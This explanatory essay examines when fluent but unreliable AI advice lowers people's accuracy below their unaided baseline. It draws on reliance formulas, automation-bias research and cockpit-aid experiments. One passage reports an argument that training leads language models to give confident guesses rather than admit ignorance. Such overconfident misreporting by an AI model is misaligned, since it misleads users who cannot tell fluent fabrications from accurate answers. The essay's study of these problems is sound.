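# When fluent but unreliable AI help is worse than no help at all

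## What it means for help to be worse than none

AI help is worse than no help when people get worse results with it than they would have alone. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, carry this risk more than most faulty tools do because their wrong answers tend to have the same grammar, layout and tone as their right ones. In the early 1980s, engineers and psychologists were already asking whether automation in control rooms and cockpits could make people's results worse.

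Suppose a woman wants to know when a parcel will arrive. On her own, she would find the date on the carrier's tracking page within two minutes. Instead she asks a chatbot that has no access to the carrier's records. If the chatbot crashes, she loses half a minute and goes to the tracking page. If it says it doesn't know because it can't see delivery records, she loses even less time and learns where to look. But if it says that such parcels take three to five working days and hers should come on Thursday, she takes Thursday morning off work. The parcel actually came on Tuesday, when nobody was home, and the driver took it back to the depot. She has lost a morning's pay and still has to cross town to fetch the parcel, because she accepted the chatbot's answer and never opened the tracking page.

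*The Polite Liar* (2025), an essay on the unearned confidence of language models, has a shorter version of the parcel story. The Thursday answer is worse than nothing because she would otherwise have used the tracking page. The *unaided baseline* is how well people do a task without the tool. Researchers estimate it from the same people, or comparable people, working alone.

### Visible and invisible failures

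A *visible failure* is one the user can notice at once, such as a crash, a refusal or a screen of gibberish. In an *abstention*, the tool gives no answer or replies that it does not know. The Thursday answer is an *invisible failure*, which the user gives no sign of noticing, typically because the output looks like a success. The term comes from *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), which examined a large archive of chatbot conversations. The paper's definition depends on what the user's side of the conversation shows, so it also covers users who were not deceived, such as someone who spots the mistake, gives up and closes the window without comment.

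Many papers call unnoticed errors "silent failures", but the phrase is confusing because a tool that returns nothing is also silent, and in the parcel story that is the harmless case. Potts and Sudhof write in their abstract that AI systems "fail silently". *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) defines a silent failure as a response that carries a success status but does not answer the request, such as when a database ignores one of the search filters. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, uses the phrase for any error whose signal never reaches a human in a form that person can act on. Some of those errors produce no output, so a reader has to check each paper's definition before comparing its figures with another's.

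Wu calls the dangerous case "fail-plausible" and gives an example from a personal-assistant system that Wu runs. A logging bug saved a web error page instead of a news summary. A language model later in the process turned the error text into an industry analysis about a crisis at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The system sent the analysis out as a routine digest, and every automatic test still passed.

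Software also has trouble with invisible failures. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested AI agents, which are language models that call other programs to carry out a task, and made one of those programs malfunction partway through. When the program returned an explicit error message, the agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent, they did so in 58.8%. The second figure overstates how well they detected the fault, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where Kraishan had broken nothing. Telling the agents to check each result made no difference to detection.

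### Harm when wrong and net effect

People can do badly when an AI tool is wrong without doing worse overall than they would unaided. The *harm when wrong* is how far they fall below their unaided baseline on the cases where the tool errs. The *net effect* is their result with the tool minus their unaided baseline, over all cases.

Invented numbers make the difference plain. A person answers 100 yes-or-no questions alone, then sees the tool's answers and may change her own.

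| | Questions | Correct alone | Correct with the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool is right | 80 | 48 (60%) | 72 (90%) | +24 |
| Tool is wrong | 20 | 12 (60%) | 4 (20%) | −8 |
| All questions | 100 | 60 (60%) | 76 (76%) | +16 |

Where the tool errs, her accuracy falls from 60% to 20%, so the harm when wrong is 40 percentage points. She still finishes 16 answers ahead overall, because she loses eight answers where the tool is wrong and gains 24 where it is right. If the tool were right on only 50 of the questions and she reacted to it in the same way, she would finish with 55 correct, five fewer than alone. These comparisons assume that every question matters equally. If one of the eight lost answers concerned a drug dose and the 24 gained ones were trivia, a count of correct answers would be the wrong measure.

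Accepting the tool's advice when it is wrong is *overreliance*, and rejecting it when it is right is *underreliance*. Both are behaviours, whereas trust is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how experiments measure trust and reliance, that people may rely on a system they distrust. Two finer measures cover only the cases where the person and the tool disagree at first. The *adoption rate*, A, is how often the person switches to the right answer when she was wrong and the tool was right. The *resistance rate*, R, is how often she keeps the right answer when she was right and the tool was wrong. Researchers call A "relative AI reliance" (RAIR) and R "relative self-reliance" (RSR). In the same example, assuming she never abandons an answer the tool agrees with, she was wrong on 32 of the 80 questions the tool got right and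 switched on 24 of those 32, so A is 75%. She was right on 12 of the questions the tool got wrong and kept her answer on 4 of them, so R is 33%.

The older way of counting can exaggerate the harm. On the 20 questions where the tool was wrong, she agreed with it 16 times in the end, which most studies would report as 80% overreliance. But she had already given the same wrong answer to eight of those questions before she saw the advice, so the tool caused only the other eight errors.

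Psychologists who study automated equipment use a related term, *automation bias*, for relying on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, which distinguishes two kinds of resulting mistakes. A *commission error* is acting on wrong advice. An *omission error* is missing something because the tool did not point it out, which can happen even when the tool says nothing false. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both kinds in an experiment with software that warns of prescribing mistakes. Participants followed incorrect warnings and overlooked mistakes that raised no warning. But prescribing errors fell sharply when the warnings were correct, so reporting only the results for wrong and missing warnings would make a useful tool look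 like a bad one.

### Why fluent writing misleads

People reasonably take good writing as a sign of knowledge. Until recently, people seldom produced a polished, detailed answer without education or effort. Economists call this a costly signal, which carries information because it is hard to fake.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines tailored writing as a signal of ability on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for coding jobs with a price and a short written proposal. Before language models came into wide use, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, since its correlation with ability was 0.55 in the paper's model of the market. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted whether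 a hired worker would complete the job successfully.

Some readers learned to rely less on tailored writing. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) followed the same site after it launched a one-click proposal writer in April 2023. It found that the correlation between tailored letters and callbacks from employers fell by 52%, with a larger drop among experienced employers, and that callbacks came to depend more on workers' reputation scores. But these employers had about 50 bids to compare for an average job, and they later found out how the work went. Someone who asks a chatbot a single question about a rash or a tax form has neither advantage.

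Readers can also be misled by how easy a text is to read. In an experiment by Reber and Schwarz, described in *Processing of veracity cues*, people saw true and false statements printed in black or yellow on a white background. They judged the easily read statements true more often than chance would predict, whether or not they were true, though the colour of the print had no bearing on their truth. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to fluent prose. Its 81 participants, given no other cue, rated fluent fabrications 6.28 on average and accurate texts 5.78, a difference well within chance. A study of that size could miss a slight ability to tell the two apart, though probably not a strong one.

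Longer explanations can also make people trust an answer too much. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues gave people answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all old models by now, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People guessed too high, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The study is about *calibration*, the match between stated or felt confidence and how often the answer is right. A well-calibrated person who is 70% sure is right about seven times in ten. The probability a model internally assigned to its answer was a better guide to accuracy than the readers' confidence, but the usual explanations did not convey it. When the researchers reworded the explanations so that a low probability came with hesitant language, people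 judged the answers better.

*The Polite Liar* attributes the models' confident writing to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the ones that score well. Raters like full, polished answers and mark down "I don't know", so the training favours a confident guess over an honest admission of ignorance. The essay argues this from how the method works and does not test it, but if it is right, developers could change how confident the models sound by training them differently.

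### Where the question came from

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt with factories and flight decks. There, the designer installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until nobody can regain control of the process, and she concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously". She mentions an early case of help that was worse than none, from a 1980 talk by A. R. Ephrath. Performance dropped with computer aiding, even without computer errors, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Bainbridge gives no figures for this case. She also cites a study in which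 an autopilot hurt performance on a simple control task but improved it in a busy cockpit simulator.

Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) gave the field the terms *misuse*, *disuse* and *abuse*. Misuse is relying too much on automation. Disuse is neglecting it, commonly because of false alarms. Abuse is when managers and designers automate a job without regard to how well people can do the work that remains. Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) illustrates misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew let it drift off course for a day. Its example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Warning people against misuse can push them into disuse, which is one reason to consider the net effect of help as well as the harm it does when it is wrong.

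### What each kind of evidence can measure

To measure the harm wrong advice does, experimenters deliberately give some people false advice and compare their answers with those of people who had no advice. Such a study cannot establish the tool's net effect, because the experimenters decide how often it errs. Flight-simulator experiments with an aid that fails on cue have the same limit. Those that include a group without the aid can measure a net effect, but only at the chosen error rate. Mathematical models can show at what error rate a given A and R turn a gain into a loss, but they cannot supply the rates.

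Only about five of the 22 reliance experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed reported how advice changed accuracy compared with no advice. In 20 of the 22, people answered first and saw the advice afterwards. Researchers need that order to calculate A and R, but it does not represent ordinary chatbot use well, because people often ask a chatbot before they have an answer of their own. Twenty of the experiments also used laypeople or online crowd workers, often on tasks outside their expertise.

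Randomised comparisons come closest to measuring net effect directly, because people are assigned the tool at random and it makes mistakes at its natural rate on the study's tasks. A good average can still hide a group of cases where people did much worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, found gains in randomised trials of detection tasks such as breast screening, while the evidence of harm came from smaller or non-randomised studies. These results need not conflict, since several of the studies that found harm looked only at cases where the AI was wrong. Hospital records cover routine use with real patients, but without random assignment, the effect of a new scanner or a change of staff can be mistaken for an effect of the software.

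Chat logs show what goes wrong in daily use and whether users object, but they don't show how those users would have done without AI. Court records list the invented citations that a judge or an opponent caught, and nobody knows how many went unnoticed. Tests of models without people measure how often a model errs and how often it abstains, but not what a person does with the answer, which can matter more than the model's score. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, GPT-4 alone far outscored the physicians, and physicians with access to it did about as well as those without.

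## A simple model of when advice lowers accuracy

In standard decision theory, free information never lowers an ideal reasoner's expected result, because she can ignore it if it is not useful. One missed parcel does not contradict this, since a good policy can still lead to a bad result by chance. But the person in the earlier example had free advice on a hundred questions and got 55 right instead of 60, so she must differ from the ideal reasoner somehow. She may be wrong about how reliable the tool is, she may have to spend time checking its answers, or she may put less effort into working out her own.

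### Why free information should not hurt

The best-known proof is by the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through it step by step. Someone has to choose among several actions and can first look at a piece of evidence at no cost. If she doesn't look, she must settle on one action whatever the evidence would have been. If she looks, she can pick the best action for each possible finding, and nothing stops her from picking the same one every time. Let f(j, k) be the probability of finding k multiplied by the expected benefit of action j given that finding. Then

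Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The left side is her expected result if she looks, and the right side is the same if she doesn't. They are equal when the same action is best whatever she finds. Frank Ramsey had proved much the same thing in a note he never published, and Torsell shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson argued for it in print in 1931. Under David Blackwell's more general theorem of 1951, one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision-maker if and only if the second is equivalent to the first with noise added.

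Good's proof holds even when the tool can be wrong, because an ideal reasoner treats the tool's answer as evidence and knows how often such answers are wrong. Suppose she gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right alone, the tool gets 60% right, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, she is right 61% of the time. If she knows only these averages, she should keep her own answer every time, and her accuracy stays at 70%.

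She can do better if she knows which questions she finds hard. Say she is 90% accurate on half of them and guessing on the other half, which still averages 70%. If she takes the tool's answer only where she would otherwise guess, her accuracy on those questions rises from 50% to 60%, and her total rises to 75%. The tool helps her even though it is less accurate than she is on average and she can't tell which of its answers are wrong.

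However, Good calculates the expected result from the person's own beliefs, so someone who wrongly thinks a tool is reliable will expect to gain from it and may lose. The proof also assumes that the evidence is free. It shows only that the expected overall value of the result to her cannot fall. That value may include the effort she saves, so her accuracy can drop even if she has made no mistake.

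Philosophers also dispute when the theorem holds. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls its general conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not hold for people with imprecise beliefs, such as someone who thinks a tool is right somewhere between 50% and 90% of the time. Most chatbot users probably have similarly imprecise beliefs about how reliable the chatbot is.

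### The net-effect formula

To see how much real people gain or lose, start with the cases where the person and the tool disagree. Advice can only gain a right answer where she was wrong and the tool was right, and she takes that chance at the adoption rate, A. It can only lose one where she was right and the tool was wrong, and she gives up her answer there at a rate of 1 − R, where R is the resistance rate. So

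net effect = P(person wrong, tool right) × A − P(person right, tool wrong) × (1 − R)

With the same 70% person and 60% tool, 100 questions divide like this:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 42 | 28 |
| Person wrong | 18 | 12 |

If A is 0.8 and R is 0.3, she accepts most advice, good or bad. She gains 0.8 × 18 = 14.4 answers and loses 0.7 × 28 = 19.6, so her accuracy falls by 5.2 percentage points, to 64.8%. A higher R would improve her result even if the tool made just as many mistakes. If R were 0.6, she would lose only 11.2 answers and finish 3.2 points ahead. If every error were visible, R would be 1 and she would gain the full 14.4 points.

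When the tool abstains, she keeps her own answer, so it has no effect on her accuracy. If it abstained on every question, she would stay at 70%, which is better than the 64.8% she gets when R is 0.3 and the tool answers everything. If it abstained only on the questions it would have gotten wrong, she would gain 14.4 points, the same as with a tool whose errors are all visible.

The formula makes the simplifying assumptions that all questions are yes-or-no and count equally, and that a person never abandons an answer the tool agrees with. It also assumes that she works out her own answer first, as carefully as she would without the tool. Experimenters need that first answer because agreeing with a tool is not the same as relying on it, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) points out. The formula also treats A and R as fixed, though people may well become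 more trusting as a tool improves.

Under these assumptions, and with independent errors, the tool accuracy at which gains and losses cancel is

break-even accuracy = h(1 − R) / [h(1 − R) + (1 − h)A]

where h is the person's own accuracy. With A at 0.8 and R at 0.3, the tool has to be right about 67% of the time. Experiments with imperfect alarms have put the crossover at about 70%, but the two figures are close only because of the numbers chosen here. With R at 0.6, a tool that is right 54% of the time is enough.

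### Telling good advice from bad

A little algebra splits the net effect into two parts:

net effect = (1 − R) × (tool's accuracy − person's accuracy) + (A + R − 1) × P(person wrong, tool right)

The first part is what she would get by switching blindly, at the same rate whether the tool was right or wrong. Blind switching moves her accuracy towards the tool's, so it helps if the tool is more accurate than she is and hurts if it is less accurate. The second part is what she gains by switching more often when the tool is right. In the losing example above, blind switching lowers her accuracy by 7 points, and her slight ability to tell good advice from bad raises it by 1.8.

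*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly distinguishes between the loss from following a tool too often or too rarely overall and the loss from failing to tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. A single reliance figure mixes the two. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of people who follow a tool in two-thirds of cases when the tool is right in two-thirds of cases. They score 100% if they override it exactly when it is wrong, but 33.3% if they override it only when it is right.

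*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides real values for the formula. It pooled more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, on tasks that included diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. When the AI was right and the person wrong (21% of cases), people adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the person right (13% of cases), people kept their own answer 80% of the time. With these figures, the formula gives a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. The paper's separate comparisons with unaided people imply a smaller gain of about 3 points, perhaps because only five of the ten datasets had the same people judge the same cases with and without advice.

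On either figure, the people in these datasets relied on the AI too little. Taking its side in every disagreement would have gained them about 8 points. A high resistance rate is therefore worth little if people get it by ignoring advice in general. Berger and colleagues propose asking a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, to settle each disagreement. These tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right, but against it in only 47% of the cases where it was wrong, because people judging on their own often made the same mistakes as the AI. The tiebreakers still did better overall because the AI was right more often than wrong in these disagreements.

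### Wrong beliefs about the tool

The simplest mistaken belief is that the tool is more accurate than it is. If a person with 70% accuracy believes that a tool with 60% accuracy is right 90% of the time, then given that belief, she should follow it whenever they disagree. Then A is 1, R is 0, and her accuracy falls from 70% to the tool's 60%.

People also make the opposite mistake and underuse good advice. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which participants saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was confident, participants would have done better to simply follow it. They gave its estimates about the right weight but had too much confidence in their own information. This mistake is unlikely to make anyone less accurate than they would be without help.

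A subtler mistake is to treat the tool as a second opinion when it relies on the same evidence as the user. If a doctor and a program have both analyzed the same X-ray, and the doctor takes the program's agreement as independent support, she counts the X-ray twice. Economists call this *correlation neglect*.

A person and a tool that rely on the same evidence tend to make the same errors, which changes the running example a good deal. The table shows the net effect in percentage points, with the person still at 70%, the tool at 60% and A at 0.8.

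| How their errors fall | R = 0.3 | R = 0.6 | R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool misses every question she misses, and ten more | −7.0 | −4.0 | 0 |
| Independent | −5.2 | +3.2 | +14.4 |
| They never miss the same question | −4.0 | +8.0 | +24.0 |

In the first row, the tool is never right where she is wrong, so it can't correct any of her errors and she does best to ignore it. At R = 0.6, shared errors turn a gain into a loss even though neither she nor the tool has become less accurate. The table uses the same A and R in every row, which may understate the harm in the first row, because people who make the same mistakes as the tool for the same reasons may also find its errors more convincing.

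*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who weighs evidence continuously instead of switching between two answers. It proves that the net effect of the AI's help equals the value of the information the AI adds to what she already knows, minus a penalty for how badly she uses it. An ideal reasoner has no penalty, so the AI cannot harm her. If she neglects correlation, the effect depends on the overlap, which is the share of the AI's evidence that she already has. Even a weak AI helps her when the overlap is below one half, but above one half the AI harms her until it reaches a certain strength. For example, if her own evidence is as precise as her background knowledge and the overlap is two-thirds, the AI harms her until its evidence is about two-thirds as precise as hers.

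*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, adds trust to the model. Someone who gives the AI's evidence only half the weight it deserves also counts the shared part less, so a weak AI harms her only if the overlap exceeds three-quarters. In that situation, teaching her to trust the AI fully would make her results worse.

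The data Kong and colleagues examined were far from the range where the model predicts harm. They used ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions alone and then saw the answer of GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. The workers gave the AI's answers about a quarter of the weight they should have, and the estimated overlap was 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. At that weight, the model predicts harm only when the overlap is above about 0.86. The overlap was higher in mathematics, at about 0.20, but still low. It might be much higher between a specialist and a program reading the same scan.

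### When a lost answer costs more than a gained one

Where lost answers matter more than gained ones, the formula needs a weight. Let c be the cost of a lost right answer, measured in gained ones. The net value is then

P(person wrong, tool right) × A − c × P(person right, tool wrong) × (1 − R)

The person with R = 0.6 gains 14.4 answers and loses 11.2, so her advantage disappears once c passes 1.29. If a lost answer counts five times as much as a gained one, the tool must be right at least 85% of the time to be worth using, instead of 54%. By Berger and colleagues' figures, their participants would have been worse off overall only if each lost answer had counted more than about 2.7 times as much as a gained one. People who score AI models make the same choice when they decide how many points to take off for a wrong answer.

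### The cost of checking

Reading a chatbot's answer takes little time, but checking whether it is right may take longer. Suppose a person can do a task by hand in 30 minutes, and a tool produces an answer in one minute that is right 60% of the time. If wrong answers are obvious, she does the task herself only when the tool fails, and the average time is 1 + 0.4 × 30 = 13 minutes. If wrong answers look right, she has to check every answer. Assuming the check catches every error, the average rises to 23 minutes if it takes ten minutes, and to 33 minutes if it takes twenty, which is slower than working without the tool.

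She could avoid that loss by not using the tool, so it occurs mainly when she underestimates the work of checking or her employer requires her to use the tool. She could also skip the check, finish in a minute and be wrong 40% of the time. In a busy office, that can look like a productivity gain until somebody finds the errors.

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes a measure of this burden for software written by AI agents. Its "verification tax" is the cost of automated tests, human review, security checks and rework, divided by the cost of generating the code. A high tax may mean that the agent writes poor code, or that the task is risky enough to justify the expense. A low tax can be dangerous if reviewers have been approving changes without reading them. Comparing the cost of checking therefore makes sense only between teams that let through a similar number of errors.

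Skipping a check can also leave more work for others. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) makes this point about scientific papers, where an author writes an argument once but each reader who wants to know whether it holds has to work through it again. If AI saves an author an hour but takes ten more minutes from each of ten careful readers, the readers lose 100 minutes in total, which is more than the author saved.

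### Lost effort

The formula assumes that people work as hard with the tool as without it, and two models show what can happen when they don't. In the first, by Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, a person sees how likely the AI is to be right and either accepts its answer or solves the problem herself. A right answer earns her γ, a wrong one costs her β, and solving the problem takes effort worth λ. If P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right, accepting pays her

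P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β

and solving the problem pays her

P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

Accepting is at least as good when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose a right answer earns her £1, a wrong one costs her £1, and avoiding the effort of answering is worth 25p to her. She should then accept any AI that is no more than 12.5 points less accurate than she is. If she is 70% accurate and accepts the 60% tool, she loses 20p per question in expected earnings but saves effort worth 25p. Her accuracy falls by 10 points, even though she knew everything relevant and chose well for herself. If the stakes were £10 each way, she would tolerate a gap of only 1.25 points. However, the person who saves the effort is often not the person harmed by the error, as when a tired clerk accepts a wrong decision about somebody else's benefits.

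Holstein and colleagues suggest paying people a bonus for right answers they work out themselves. In theory, a bonus of λ / P_H, about 36p in this example, exactly offsets the effort. They tested two kinds of bonus with 180 people who classified distorted photographs, keeping maximum pay the same as in a group with no bonus. A bonus offered only where the AI had low confidence reduced overreliance and improved the results. A bonus offered on every picture led some participants to pursue the bonus at the expense of accuracy.

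In the second model, from Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a better tool can lead to a worse joint result. A recruiter has to decide whether a candidate is good. The tool gives a score between 0 and 1, and good candidates tend to score higher. After seeing the score, the recruiter can go along with it or study the application, which takes effort but always reveals whether the candidate is good. She studies the application only when the score leaves her unsure. A more precise tool leaves her unsure less often, so she studies fewer applications and misses more of the tool's remaining errors.

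Suppose half the candidates are good and the effort of studying an application cancels out 0.4 of the value of a right decision. She then studies an application only if the candidate has a 40% to 60% chance of being good, given the score. The results below use Dell'Acqua's score distribution.

| Tool's accuracy alone | Applications she studies | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 100% | 100% |
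| 65% | 41% | 83% |
| 75% | 20% | 84% |
| 88% | 8% | 91% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

A tool that is right 65% of the time is worse for accuracy than a coin toss, because nobody relies on a coin toss. This does not contradict Good's theorem, because the recruiter herself gains from the advice. Her payoff after subtracting effort is 0.76 with the 75% tool, compared with 0.60 when she studies every application. The employer is worse off because he wanted accurate decisions.

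The size of the drop depends on the assumption that effort always reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua says this assumption is for mathematical simplicity and expects a J-shaped curve without it, with the best tools beating unaided people. The paper's finding that unjustified distrust of the tool makes decisions more accurate also depends on this assumption, because distrust in the model only makes people try harder. If the tool were more accurate than a careful person, distrust could lead her to overrule it when it was right.

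Experimental results differ on how much the lost effort matters. In Dell'Acqua's own experiment, recruiters were less accurate with the better of two imperfect tools. Agarwal and colleagues ran a fact-checking experiment and measured effort by the time people took, whether they clicked a search link and whether they reported using an outside source. People tried less when the AI was confident, but this made their own judgments only slightly less precise, and more informative AI estimates still led to more accurate answers.

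## Flight-simulator and alarm experiments

In the late 1990s, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran an influential experiment on automated cockpit aids. People using the aid made many errors they would not have made alone, but they still scored higher overall than those without it.

Skitka's *Automation*, a final report for NASA, gives the fullest account. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press the right button for each of 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone or the aircraft passing a marked point on the map. Half of the students had a computer aid that displayed a message when an event occurred and named the button to press.

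The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events. It failed to announce six, and on another six it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. It was therefore 94% reliable at announcing events and 94% reliable in its directives. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right.

| | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
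| Aid is right | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| Aid is silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| Aid gives a wrong directive | 6 | 2.08 | 6.00 | −3.92 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

When the aid was silent, students who had it missed 2.44 of the six events on average, and students without it missed 0.18. Any button press, even the wrong one, counted as noticing the event. The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The unaided students had no directives to follow, so Skitka gives no separate score for them on those events, but the totals add up only if they got full marks.

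The aid therefore did a lot of harm when it was wrong, on about six of the 12 events where it failed. The net effect was still a gain of five events, because the aid helped a little on each of the many events where it worked. If students had reacted the same way to a less reliable aid, the gain would have disappeared at an overall reliability of about 80%. It would also have disappeared if each failure had counted more than 1.8 times as much as a routine event, which is easy to imagine in a real cockpit.

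Readers of *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) could easily miss the gain. The abstract states that unaided participants "out-performed" those with the aid, which is true of the events where the aid failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the results as a warning about modern cockpit design.

The students followed two-thirds of the aid's wrong directives even though they underrated its reliability, so exaggerated trust does not explain their errors. On average they thought the aid announced about 81% of events and gave correct directives about 82% of the time, when the true figure for both was 94%. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Those who estimated that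 the aid failed more often made fewer errors, although one passage in Skitka's report states the reverse, apparently by mistake.

The aided students handed over part of the job, but this did not visibly help them with the rest. They kept the symbol on the target no better than the unaided students and reported just as much effort.

### The 70% crossover

In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled 35 comparisons between aided and unaided people from earlier experiments to find out how reliable an aid must be before it is better than nothing. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a dissertation on how people use faulty aids, puts the number of studies they drew on at 20, but *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a re-analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, puts it at 16.

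Wickens and Dixon gave each comparison a score of 1 if people did significantly better with the aid than without it, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons scored 2 or −2 because one aid did significantly better or worse than another aid that already differed from no aid. They plotted the scores against reliability, the share of events on which the aid was right, and fitted a straight line. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. Below that point, an aid was more likely to hurt than to help. The line was steeper when people had a heavy workload, presumably because they had less time to look at the instruments themselves.

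The scoring method has a weakness, since the same difference between groups can earn a 1 in a large study and a 0 in a small one. Rein and colleagues measured the size of each effect instead, dividing the difference between the groups by the spread of their scores. They found 34 usable comparisons in 12 studies, and their line was

effect = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

It crosses zero at 65%, close to the original figure, but the confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found that aided people did worse than unaided people. Both came from the same research group and used similar flight tasks, and without them Rein and colleagues could not have calculated a crossover.

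Results also vary widely between tasks at similar levels of reliability. In one of the two studies that found harm, an aid with 60% reliability lowered performance in simulated flight by more than two standard deviations. In an artificial visual search task, an aid with 67% reliability raised performance by about three standard deviations. This is probably partly because people need more help on some tasks than on others. Under the earlier break-even formula, with A at 0.8 and R at 0.3, an aid has to be right 89% of the time to help someone who is 90% accurate alone, but only 47% of the time to help someone who is guessing.

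Reliability is also hard to define when an aid stays silent most of the time. Rein and colleagues wanted to know whether Conflict Probe, a program that warns air traffic controllers that two aircraft may come too close, was accurate enough to display more widely. Its reliability was above the whole confidence interval for the crossover if they counted the many pairs of aircraft it correctly ignored as successes, and below the whole interval if they didn't.

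A later experiment found no clear harm from an aid that was well below 70% reliable. Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, had people decide whether a signal was present, either alone or with an aid that was 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The two better aids improved their performance, but the 60% aid did not. People gave all three aids too little weight. This made almost no difference to their performance with the 60% aid, which they were right to discount, but with the 96% aid they did far worse than they could have.

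Schuler's meta-analysis also suggests that people adjust to a less reliable aid by checking it more. It covers experiments in which people do a second task while an aid monitors for problems, and it distinguishes people who follow the aid blindly from those who check its output against other information. The more often an aid's alarms were right, the more often people acted on them without checking (a regression coefficient of 0.74). They responded even more strongly to how often the aid's silence correctly meant there was no problem (0.89).

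But checking an aid takes attention away from other work, so the aid can lower the combined result even when people are suitably cautious about it. In Schuler's dual-task research, participants accepted some loss of accuracy in spotting threats so they could attend more to a tracking task. A drop in accuracy on the aided task may therefore be a deliberate trade-off, much like saving effort in Holstein and colleagues' model.

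### Misses and false alarms

Two aids with the same overall reliability can fail in different ways. Schuler gives an example with 100 events, of which 40 are real threats:

| | Threat | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 32 | 24 |
| Silence | 8 | 36 |

The aid catches 80% of the threats and is right on 68% of all events. But when it sounds an alarm, there is a threat only 57% of the time, and when it is silent, there is no threat 82% of the time. A user has to decide separately how readily to act on an alarm and how far to relax during silence.

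Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked where people looked while they flew a simulated drone. Some had no aid for detecting faults, some had a perfect one, and others had one that was 60% reliable and prone either to misses or to false alarms. People whose aid tended to miss faults looked less at the ground they were meant to search. Those whose aid tended to raise false alarms were slower to check the instruments when it sounded. Both responses are reasonable, but the first harms the ground search and the second harms the handling of faults.

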